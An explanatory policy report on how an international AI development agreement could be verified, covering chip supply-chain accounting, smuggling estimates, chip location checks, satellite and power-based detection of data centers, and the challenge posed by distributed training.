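A factory prints the circuits of an AI chip on a silicon disc called a wafer, using lithography machines that project patterns of light. Workers cut the wafer into pieces called dies. A packaging plant then joins the working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the dies in use. A server maker installs the finished chips, often eight per server.

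Each stage gives a separate estimate of production. The number and speed of lithography machines give only a loose upper limit on the number of AI wafers, because the same machines also make chips for phones and laptops. Wafer records are more useful. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers of a large AI chip, with room for about 60 dies on each. If 70 percent of the dies work, the factory has made 420,000 working chips, and if 80 percent work, it has made 480,000. Chipmakers usually keep this percentage secret, so a cheat could report 70 percent instead of 80 and hide 60,000 chips.

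Memory records would limit this kind of cheating. If each chip needs five memory stacks and the memory makers delivered 2.2 million, the packaging plant can't have finished more than 440,000 chips. A factory that claimed 420,000 could be hiding at most 20,000. The packaging plant's own count might lower that maximum further. To hide more, the factory would need false records at other companies, often in other countries.

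### Where the supply chain is narrow

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 facilities that make the most advanced AI chips. They think that tracking critical equipment, especially extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, could probably prevent covert chip production for years. Chinese companies are building alternatives at every stage:

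| Stage | Main suppliers outside China | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML of the Netherlands, the only seller of EUV machines | Older deep ultraviolet machines, many of them already in China |
| Making the chip | TSMC of Taiwan, which makes most AI chips | SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT, which is trying to catch up |
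| Advanced packaging | TSMC and a few others | Several Chinese packaging companies |

The Chinese companies produce less than their foreign rivals, but they weaken the cross-checks because one government has authority over all of them. A false figure at SMIC could come with matching false figures for memory and packaging, so foreign inspectors would need access to the plants. China would have a similar worry about American companies such as Google, which uses many of the chips it designs, so no outside buyer can confirm how many it has.

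Inspectors would also have to track the machines that make chips. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict sales of deep ultraviolet and etching machines to China. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that lawmakers want to stop Chinese firms from buying equipment for older factories and later moving it to more advanced ones. Inspectors would miss such moves if they recorded each machine only once.

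Chips can also reach restricted buyers through a closely watched chokepoint in production. A chipmaker's records may be right about how many chips it made but wrong about who received them. The United States has restricted sales to Huawei since 2019. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that some of Huawei's AI chips nevertheless came from TSMC. When the paper was written, American officials were investigating how this had happened.

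ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used public information to estimate the computing capacity available to China in 2026:

| Source of chips | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

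The ranges are narrowest where companies publish sales. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made total, and much of the uncertainty there comes from converting its chips into H100-equivalents. The conversion can also mislead because Nvidia's H20 counts as only about 15 percent of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better at running finished models. Inspectors would do better to count each type of chip separately and convert afterward.

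A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing that China's AI models seem to need, also came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims to be right only to within a factor of ten. It raised its median estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single criminal case.

### Smuggling into China as a test

The United States has banned sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies still badly want them, so smugglers bring them in and have to hide them from customs officers, investigators and journalists. This smuggling is the closest thing to a full-scale test of whether hidden chips are found.

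Early forecasts of chip smuggling were far too low. In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, thought that smugglers had moved only hundreds of controlled chips that year. They estimated that a deliberate large-scale effort could bring in 5,500 in 2025 if governments took no new countermeasures, with a 95 percent range of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's later median estimate for 2025 was 280,000 chips, about 50 times their central estimate and above the top of their range. Grunewald and Aird did correctly identify how large-scale smuggling might work, including the use of cloud companies set up as fronts.

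CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated many possible outcomes for two smuggling routes, one using shell companies that bought small quantities from resellers and the other using cloud companies that bought in bulk. It based the inputs on reported cases where possible.

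The CNAS researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Where sellers gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing of separate cards. This implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, although sellers may have exaggerated or advertised the same chips more than once. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling.

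Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and about a third of China's computing capacity. Epoch AI reached it by combining two estimates:

- The diversion estimate starts with chips that reportedly left legitimate supply chains. It allows for false allegations and undiscovered cases, and its median is 530,000.
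- The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, then allows for sales that bypass dealers. Its median is 700,000.

The two estimates overlap, but they are not fully independent because some reports describe both the diversion and the resale of the same chips. Nobody knows how many other chips are counted in both estimates under different descriptions.

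Serial numbers would make the comparison much more useful, because the total number of smuggled chips could then be estimated the way biologists estimate fish populations. Suppose investigators abroad traced 300 diverted chips, reporters in China found 100 smuggled ones, and 30 serial numbers appeared on both lists. If the two groups had searched independently, the investigators' 300 chips would be about 30 percent of all smuggled chips, so the total would be around 1,000.

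### What a public trace is worth

Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents, about 45 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate. This percentage does not measure how likely investigators are to detect a hidden chip.

Nobody has measured the total amount of smuggling. Epoch AI's diversion estimate assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of it has come to light, although a footnote gives 60 percent as the upper figure. Epoch AI chose a middle value of about 25 percent, partly based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its estimate of the total depends on this assumption, so dividing the known cases by that total cannot test the assumption. Across Epoch AI's range for the total, the share with a public trace runs from under 20 percent to nearly all.

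The known share also depends heavily on two cases. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged people connected with the server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI counts about 141,000 H100-equivalents for this case and 111,000 for Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Together these make up almost 90 percent of the total in its table of cases. If neither case had become public, the known total would have been about 30,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 5 percent of the same median.

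The allegations against Megaspeed come from a chip count much like the one inspectors would make. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had cataloged equipment equal to about 86,000 at the company's sites, a difference of about 50,000. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators in December that Nvidia had found no proof Megaspeed smuggled them. Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating.

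The discovery also came late. The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports that Huang testified he had learned of a federal investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, but that Nvidia kept selling to the company until summer 2025. The Supermicro indictment describes $510 million of servers reaching China in April and May 2025, almost a year before the charges. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments, so investigators detect far more chips than they intercept.

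Even in a good smuggling case, investigators may identify a broker without locating a computer, and almost none of the evidence is about finding whole clusters. It is especially hard to learn about small clusters from this evidence, because one huge case can account for most of a total measured in chips.

Conditions would also differ under an international agreement. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise to strangers, which a secret state project would not need to do. But the American search has been poorly funded. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, while the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls had about $55 million a year for that work. Two governments that both wanted an agreement to last could search much harder, and their spies may already know of cases the public does not.

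### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help prove its location by answering signals over a network. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least about 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

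The server also has to verify which chip answered. Each chip can hold a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign its replies. If somebody extracted the key, a different device could answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could resist the most capable states. In November 2024 they expected a new, more secure generation of chips to take at least two years. They thought a separate security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure might be quicker, with one to two years for development and another for production and fitting. Somebody would need physical access to each existing chip to install it.

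Nvidia already has a software tool for this, called Fleet Intelligence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on each server sends operating data to Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also estimates the chips' locations from communication delays.

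On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It also promised to visit customers after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. At the time, the tool covered a little over 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, they would make up only a little over 1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's comparison. Nvidia gave no deadline for the new requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company announced no penalties.

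Visits after delivery would be useful mainly if they continued. One reported order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia's staff, yet Epoch AI lists the chips as diverted. Regular signals from each chip would at least show when it stopped responding, but inspectors would still have to find out whether it had moved, broken down or lost its connection.

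The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it in March 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, quotes a passage from the bill that counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a security mechanism. The Commerce Department could therefore choose audits instead of location signals, although Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional press release that says the bill requires location verification. The department would have a year after the bill became law to impose a requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to prepare.

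The chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. Its American trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found location signals were the cheapest option. Nvidia later decided to require its own tool, which makes Foster's account more plausible.

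The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Several lawmakers wanted to attach it and similar proposals to the annual defense bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defense bill's future as uncertain.

Even if Congress passed it, the Chip Security Act would be an export control, not an inspection system for both sides. It would not track chips that stay in the United States or chips that Huawei makes in China. A chip's location also does not show who is using it, since Chinese companies already rent a great deal of computing capacity abroad.

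### New chips and old ones

New chips are much easier to track because inspectors can record each serial number before the chip leaves the factory, then require the seller and buyer to report every transfer. If a data center declares 20,000 chips and 1,000 are missing, inspectors who check 60 randomly chosen serial numbers have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, as long as nobody can substitute a fake. The chain of custody has to continue through packaging plants, server makers, distributors and cloud companies, but each of them knows from the start that it will be asked for its records.

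Old chips have no such record. Scher and Thiergart wrote that millions of them already existed and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. Nvidia knows its first customers, but many chips have changed hands since. Huang told senators that smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer". If investigators could trace 95 percent of chips through each sale, they would lose track of almost a fifth of those sold four times.

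Investigators would have to reconstruct the earlier history from invoices, customs forms, repair records and owners' declarations. An amnesty for people who came forward might help, since many owners of smuggled chips are ordinary businesses, but it would do little to persuade a government that wanted a secret reserve. Scher and Thiergart also suggest moving chips into fewer data centers, while letting their owners keep and use them. Anyone who had agreed to this and still held a large cluster elsewhere would be easier to accuse.

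Chips wear out over time, but how quickly is uncertain, and ChinaTalk's count still includes chips that have burnt out. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of the chips in a year. Technicians can restart or repair some faulty chips, so the rate of permanent loss was probably lower.

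A government could use this uncertainty to hide chips. Suppose a country bought a million chips four years ago. About 922,000 still work if 2 percent of the surviving chips fail each year, but only about 686,000 do if 9 percent fail. A government whose chips failed at the lower rate could claim the higher one and hide about 236,000 working chips. Inspectors could prevent this in the future by counting a chip as scrapped only after seeing its remains and checking its serial number, but they can't do that for chips that owners have already thrown away.

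Waiting for hidden chips to fail would also take too long. At an annual failure rate of 9 percent, half would still work after about seven years, and at 2 percent, after 34. Chips in storage might last longer than chips in constant use. A covert project would have more trouble with repairs because it could not openly ask the manufacturer for help, but according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can fix Nvidia's hardware.

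### How many chips could still be missing

Inspectors could reasonably say that almost all chips were accounted for if

- the makers' serial numbers agreed with wafer, memory and packaging records to within a fraction of a percent, including at Chinese plants
- verified and provably scrapped chips made up at least 99 percent of the total
- surprise checks of randomly chosen owners almost never found a missing chip or one that was not on the list

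An unlisted chip would be the most worrying discovery, because it could mean that a factory had made many more. Dealers and repair shops could provide another check. If 990 of the 1,000 secondhand chips they handled were on the list, the list would probably cover about 99 percent of the chips in ordinary trade. It might cover a smaller share of the chips in secret clusters, which would never go to a public repair shop.

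Public estimates fall far short of this standard. ChinaTalk's estimate of legal purchases, its most precise category, could be 14 percent too high or 24 percent too low. Inspectors would need the companies' private records and physical checks to produce better estimates.

Even an excellent count could miss a large number of chips. The table assumes a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. It compares the missing chips with the 10^24 FLOP training limit that Scher and colleagues proposed, assuming that the chips work together at 40 percent of an H100's usual 16-bit training speed.

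| Share unaccounted for | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 600,000 | A little over 1 hour |
| 1 percent | 200,000 | About 3.5 hours |
| 0.1 percent | 20,000 | About 35 hours |
| 0.01 percent | 2,000 | About 2 weeks |

At the same speed, it would take about five years with the 16 H100-equivalents that the proposed agreement would let people keep outside monitored facilities. Counting 99.99 percent of the world's chips would therefore not rule out a forbidden training run at that limit. Plan A expects governments to find 98.5 percent, which would leave 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the plan's safety depends on how far a project could get with that many.

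The missing chips would be most dangerous if one actor held most of them. A remainder of 200,000 might be scattered among thousands of small companies that kept poor records, or it might be in one state's secret data center. The smuggling evidence fits both patterns, since some dealers described orders of 200 or 300 chips while two alleged schemes account for most of the known total. A worldwide count can't show which is the case, but separate balances for each country and company could narrow the possibilities.

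## Finding data centers from above and by their power use

Chips need a building with electricity and cooling, so anyone who can't account for every chip can look for the buildings instead. A government can do much of this from outside, using its own satellites and intelligence on foreign power grids. These methods are called national technical means because a state uses them on its own, without the inspected state's cooperation.

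### What outsiders can observe

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a large AI data center needs a lot of machinery, much of it outdoors, to bring in the power and remove the heat.

| What outsiders observe | What it reveals about capacity | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Floor area, likely opening date and sometimes the planned rows of computers | Whether the building will hold AI chips |
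| Cooling equipment | How much heat the site can remove, and so roughly how much power its computers can use | How hard the computers are working |
| Substations and generators | The most power that the site can draw | Whether neighbors share the supply |
| Heat | Whether the site is running | What is producing the heat |
| Grid load | How much electricity the site actually uses | What the computers are doing with it |
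| Fiber-optic cables | Whether the site can exchange a lot of data with other places | What data the cables carry |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers tell AI data centers from warehouses and factories. They look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation nearby. No single feature is enough to identify a data center, and designs vary. In China, for example, a rectangular building often covers the substation.

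Heat could help reveal data centers whose equipment is out of sight. Wasil, Reed and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from a large cluster is difficult to mask (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which is fine enough to tell neighboring buildings apart. But heat alone may not identify a data center, because other buildings, such as foundries and bakeries, are hot too.

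Records of electricity use would show whether a site is running and how heavily, but outsiders often can't get them, even in open countries. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) says that researchers have to estimate American data centers' consumption from incomplete data. The advocacy group wants Congress to make owners report it, with separate figures for training models and for running finished ones. A foreign government would have to rely on spies or on what the other country agreed to share.

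Power records are much better at finding a large site than a particular training run. Even a perfect electricity meter would miss a violation of a strict training limit. A run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 980 megawatt-hours, roughly what 100 American homes use in a year, assuming the training speed given earlier and 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other overheads.

### Two announced sites seen from space

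The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) tested what ordinary commercial satellite images can show. The author, a trained imagery analyst, studied a data center under construction in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and one already running in Memphis, Tennessee.

Images of the Ajman site were a better guide to progress than press releases from its builder, Khazna. The company announced the project in October 2024. It planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts (MW) each and said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. But a photograph taken 18 days earlier shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. By then, Khazna had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

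The Memphis site was Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and held 200,000 AI chips. Two of its three substations had published capacities. The third was about the same size as the larger of these, which suggested a capacity of about 150 MW, and the local utility later confirmed this. Together the three provide about 300 MW. An estimate from the cooling equipment gave a much wider range, 200 to 500 MW. At the site's average of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that range corresponds to 133,000 to 333,000 chips, so an owner could add tens of thousands of undeclared chips and still be within it.

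Photographs also exposed a violation at Colossus. The site had permission for 15 gas turbines, but pictures from an aircraft hired by campaigners showed 35 in spring 2025. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Counting outdoor objects at a known address is a nearly ideal task for aerial and satellite photographs.

### How well cooling equipment predicts power

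Epoch AI launched its Frontier Data Centers Hub in November 2025 with data on 13 large American sites, which had the computing power of about 2.5 million H100 chips, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By November 2026, the database listed 99 sites, most of them in the United States, whose computers could draw a total of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated that it then covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent.

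To size a site, the researchers count its cooling units and measure their fans. They then apply a statistical model based on manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products:

*IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

IT power is the power that the computers and network equipment use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Multiplying IT power by another factor, usually 1.2 to 1.4, gives the whole site's peak power.

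At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit for the site implied. At sites where they had another figure for comparison, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so its estimate for a site that uses 140 MW would usually be between 100 and 196 MW.

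The 77 to 118 percent range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers adjusted the model using the same data they compared it against. Errors can be much larger when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building, which they recognized as impossible. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

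Satellite images can also show that a data center is running. Epoch AI's researchers concluded that buildings at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, were running, because moving fans had left colored streaks in the images and water vapor had condensed above some of the cooling towers. They also concluded that one of the site's three zones was not for AI, because it lacked the cooling that AI would need. But they sometimes can't tell who uses a data center or how much of it each user has, and the images don't show what the computers are calculating.

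### Sizing a known site and finding an unknown one

These results show much more about how well analysts can measure data centers than about how well they can discover them. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. Even Horinger began with an official ceremony. At Ajman, the earliest image in the Federation's study shows two fenced construction yards five months before Khazna announced the data center. Analysts know what the yards were for only because of that announcement.

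The 45 percent coverage is therefore not the probability of detecting a data center. Some of the missing capacity is in places that Epoch AI knows about but has not studied, and some is in data centers under 100 MW, which it concedes could add up to a lot of capacity. And none of the owners was trying to hide a large project from inspectors.

While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, Epoch AI's researchers happened to notice others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. In Mississippi, they knew only the county, and found Amazon's buildings by searching it for cleared land and a familiar shape. In both cases they were searching a small area and had a good idea of what to look for. The Federation's author doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centers without knowing where to look, because many of the buildings look too generic.

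Searching a whole country would cost more, but a large state could afford it. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, so photographing all of China once at that price would cost around $144 million. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images in which researchers can spot newly cleared land. Sorting through the images would be harder than paying for them, because analysts would have to pick out data centers from a vast number of factories and warehouses. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a count of more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024.

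Suppose software checked 50,000 large industrial buildings, one of which was a covert data center. If it had a 90 percent chance of flagging the data center and a 1 percent chance of flagging each of the others, analysts would have about 500 false alarms to investigate. An intelligence agency could manage that by comparing the list with power lines, purchases and intercepted messages. But these error rates are invented, and the Federation describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. Before relying on such a search, governments could test it by having analysts look for data centers in a region where someone else already knew every location.

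### The power needed for 100,000 chips

Larger sites stand out more easily. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts. When Epoch AI has no better figure, it multiplies a chip's power by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment, which gives about 1.2 kilowatts per H100. Epoch AI's *Estimation* cites an average overhead of 14 percent for cooling and other services at specialized AI data centers in 2023, which brings the total to about 1.4 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would therefore draw about 140 megawatts.

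This is as much electricity as about 130,000 American homes use, but a steelworks with a large electric arc furnace can draw a similar amount while melting scrap. An aluminum smelter using 140 MW all year would produce about 88,000 tonnes of metal, and big smelters produce several times as much. A utility's engineers would certainly notice a new 140 MW customer, but an analyst who saw only the total load of an industrial region might not.

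The largest AI data centers are now much bigger. By late 2026 the computers at Colossus 2, also in Memphis, could draw 1,246 MW, about ten times as much as those in the 100,000-chip example. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A cluster that would have been among the world's largest two years ago would now be one of many.

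Newer chips also do the same work with less electricity. Dividing Epoch AI's estimates of power by its estimates of computing capacity shows how much this varies:

| Equipment | IT power for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei chips at Horinger, 2026 | 210 MW |
| H100s | 122 MW |
| Google chips at Omaha, 2026 | 119 MW |
| Mostly newer chips at Colossus 2, 2026 | 84 MW |
| Google chips at Omaha, projected for 2028 | 44 MW |

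The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which projects that the site's computing capacity will more than quadruple while its power rises by only two thirds. A Chinese project limited to Huawei's current chips would be easier to spot than one using smuggled Nvidia chips.

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a cluster as capable as the 140 MW one would need only about 34 MW after three years. If algorithms also kept cutting the necessary computation by a factor of three each year, the power needed to train a system of a given ability would fall almost fivefold annually, from 140 MW to about 29 MW after one year and 6 MW after two. A covert project would get the hardware part of this reduction only if it could obtain new chips, which are the easiest to track from the factory.

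### Training one model at many sites

Searching for large buildings works only if a large training run needs one, which was mostly true until recently. In each step of training, thousands of chips process different portions of the data, then combine their results to adjust the model. No chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished. Over an ordinary internet connection, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for each other's results. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years.

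Distributed training reduces the waiting by having the sites communicate less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then share and combine the changes to their copies and continue from the result. *INTELLECT-1 Release*, a discussion of an early project, describes a 2024 test with a model of 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Four groups of computers communicated only once every 125 steps and matched a normal run, but they needed 20 percent more computation.

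Compression reduces the traffic further. If each of a model's 72 billion parameters takes two bytes, sending a full set of changes at 60 megabits per second takes more than five hours. Compressing the changes by a factor of 146 cuts the time to a little over two minutes.

*Covenant-72B* (March 2026) achieved that much compression. It reports training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text) over ordinary internet links, with participants free to join and leave. It describes this as the largest collaborative decentralized training run to date, and the model as competitive with models of similar scale trained in the normal way.

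Other companies claim distributed training at larger scales, but their claims are harder to assess. Macrocosmos announces training at the scale of 100 billion parameters in *Orion-100B*, its own account of the work. It objects that Covenant's method requires every participant to have enough memory for the whole model, which limits the model's size. 0G says its DiLoCoX system has handled 107 billion parameters, but presents this as a demonstration of the software, whereas Covenant's team released a finished model that anyone can download.

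Covenant-72B is still well behind the frontier. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly an eighth of what DeepSeek-R1 needed. But that is just under half of the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues proposed, so volunteers on the open internet have almost reached the level that a strict agreement would forbid.

A state or a large company would have better network connections than volunteers. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its original Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, using its own fast network and the ordinary method of synchronizing at every step. Public estimates imply that the training used between 49,000 and 78,000 chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method that lets distant groups of chips work without staying synchronized. NeuronFeed's *Google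 DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* reports that the method needs 0.84 gigabits per second across eight data centers, compared with 198 for conventional training.

Some parts of AI development are even easier to divide among sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* points out that much of the computation in a very large future project would go to generating artificial training data and to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Separate sites can do most of this with little communication. Results from ordinary training may therefore understate how much of a project its owners could spread across sites.

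Suppose a covert project needed 100,000 H100s at one site, or 120,000 if it split the work among 20 sites. Each of the 20 would have 6,000 chips and draw about 8.4 MW. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide already exceed 10 MW, so neither a site's power use nor its building would attract much attention.

Splitting a project among 20 sites gives searchers more chances to find one. If each site independently had a 10 percent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one would be exposed is 88 percent. At 3 percent each, it is 46 percent. More sites also mean more technicians, landlords and deliveries, and regular data traffic between sites, which inspectors could restrict at declared sites. But someone who found one site would have found only a twentieth of the project, and might mistake it for a small company's forgotten server room.

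### Whether to track chips or buildings

Because of distributed training, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centers. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in groups of 5,000, with each group drawing about 6 MW. They also say that more than 80 percent of data center power goes to work other than AI. A rule that opened every medium-sized data center to inspection for AI chips would therefore cover many irrelevant sites, including some that host governments' classified networks.

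Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting data centers from outside. They argue that satellites, power data and customs records could plausibly reveal large AI facilities, and that many governments already have experience with such methods. The scale of the largest projects supports their argument. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, will use as much electricity as the population of Seattle and take a few thousand workers about two years to build. Foreign intelligence services would very likely notice a government building such a place, even if it hid the computers underground.

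Most of this disagreement is about the size of the data centers. Wasil and colleagues accept that an owner could disguise a data center as another kind of facility that uses a lot of power, or split it into smaller data centers. Scher and Thiergart think an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and data centers. Searching for buildings works well against a project that needs a gigawatt in one place, but poorly against one that can use 20 sites of 8 MW. If an agreement is meant to last decades, Scher and Thiergart have the stronger case, because chips and distributed training are both improving.

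A chip count limits how many chips a covert project could have in total, while a search for buildings limits how many it could safely keep in one place. Suppose the count left 300,000 H100s unaccounted for, roughly what Plan A allows for. Together they would draw 420 MW. If searchers could reliably find any undeclared site above 50 MW, the owner would have to spread the chips over at least nine sites, which would slow training and increase the risk of exposure.

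### Monitoring by intelligence agencies

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommended that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor foreign computing capacity. The agencies would combine intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain to learn where other countries have large amounts of compute and what they use it for. The institute compares this to how the agencies track nuclear material to support the IAEA's investigations.

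The institute's first reason is that equipment for checking declared data centers is useful only if governments are confident that there are no large undeclared ones. Its second is that governments may want a deal before such equipment is ready. The institute writes that barely 50 people in the world are working on the technology, even by an optimistic count. Until the equipment is ready, intelligence agencies would probably have to provide much of the assurance.

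A government could begin this kind of search at once, without anyone's permission, but the results would reassure only that government. China would have little reason to trust an American finding that no covert project existed in the United States, so it would need to run its own search. Other countries would have to trust one of the two. Intelligence agencies also protect their sources, so it is difficult to show others the evidence behind an accusation.

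An agreement could make this kind of monitoring more effective. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or concealing weapons from them, and Wasil and colleagues suggest similar commitments for AI. If the rules required owners to leave cooling equipment and substations in view, a large covered site would itself be a violation, and inspectors could demand an explanation without first proving that it contained chips.

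## Tests of monitoring inside known data centers

A complete list of data centers would not show what their computers are doing. If a company hid forbidden training among its ordinary work at a declared site, the building, power use and number of chips could all still match the declaration. Inspectors who want to rule out secret projects therefore also have to check the work done at sites they already know about.

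Most proposals depend on telling training apart from inference, though the same chips can do both. Training creates or changes a model by repeatedly running it on examples, measuring its errors and adjusting its parameters. Inference uses a finished model to turn a prompt into an answer, one token at a time, without changing the parameters.

An agreement might ban large training runs but let companies keep running approved models, which is called inference. Running a model that inspectors have already tested does not make it more capable, and letting companies keep serving their customers would cost far less than shutting them down. But inference can also contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation consists of running a model while it practices tasks, and an inspector who saw only the practice would see inference. An approved model could also produce training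 data for a hidden cluster elsewhere.

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims that an owner might want to prove: that the chips are doing only inference, that the model is one that passed certain tests, or that training is following agreed code and data. Amodo, an engineering company, is still building the tools to check such claims.

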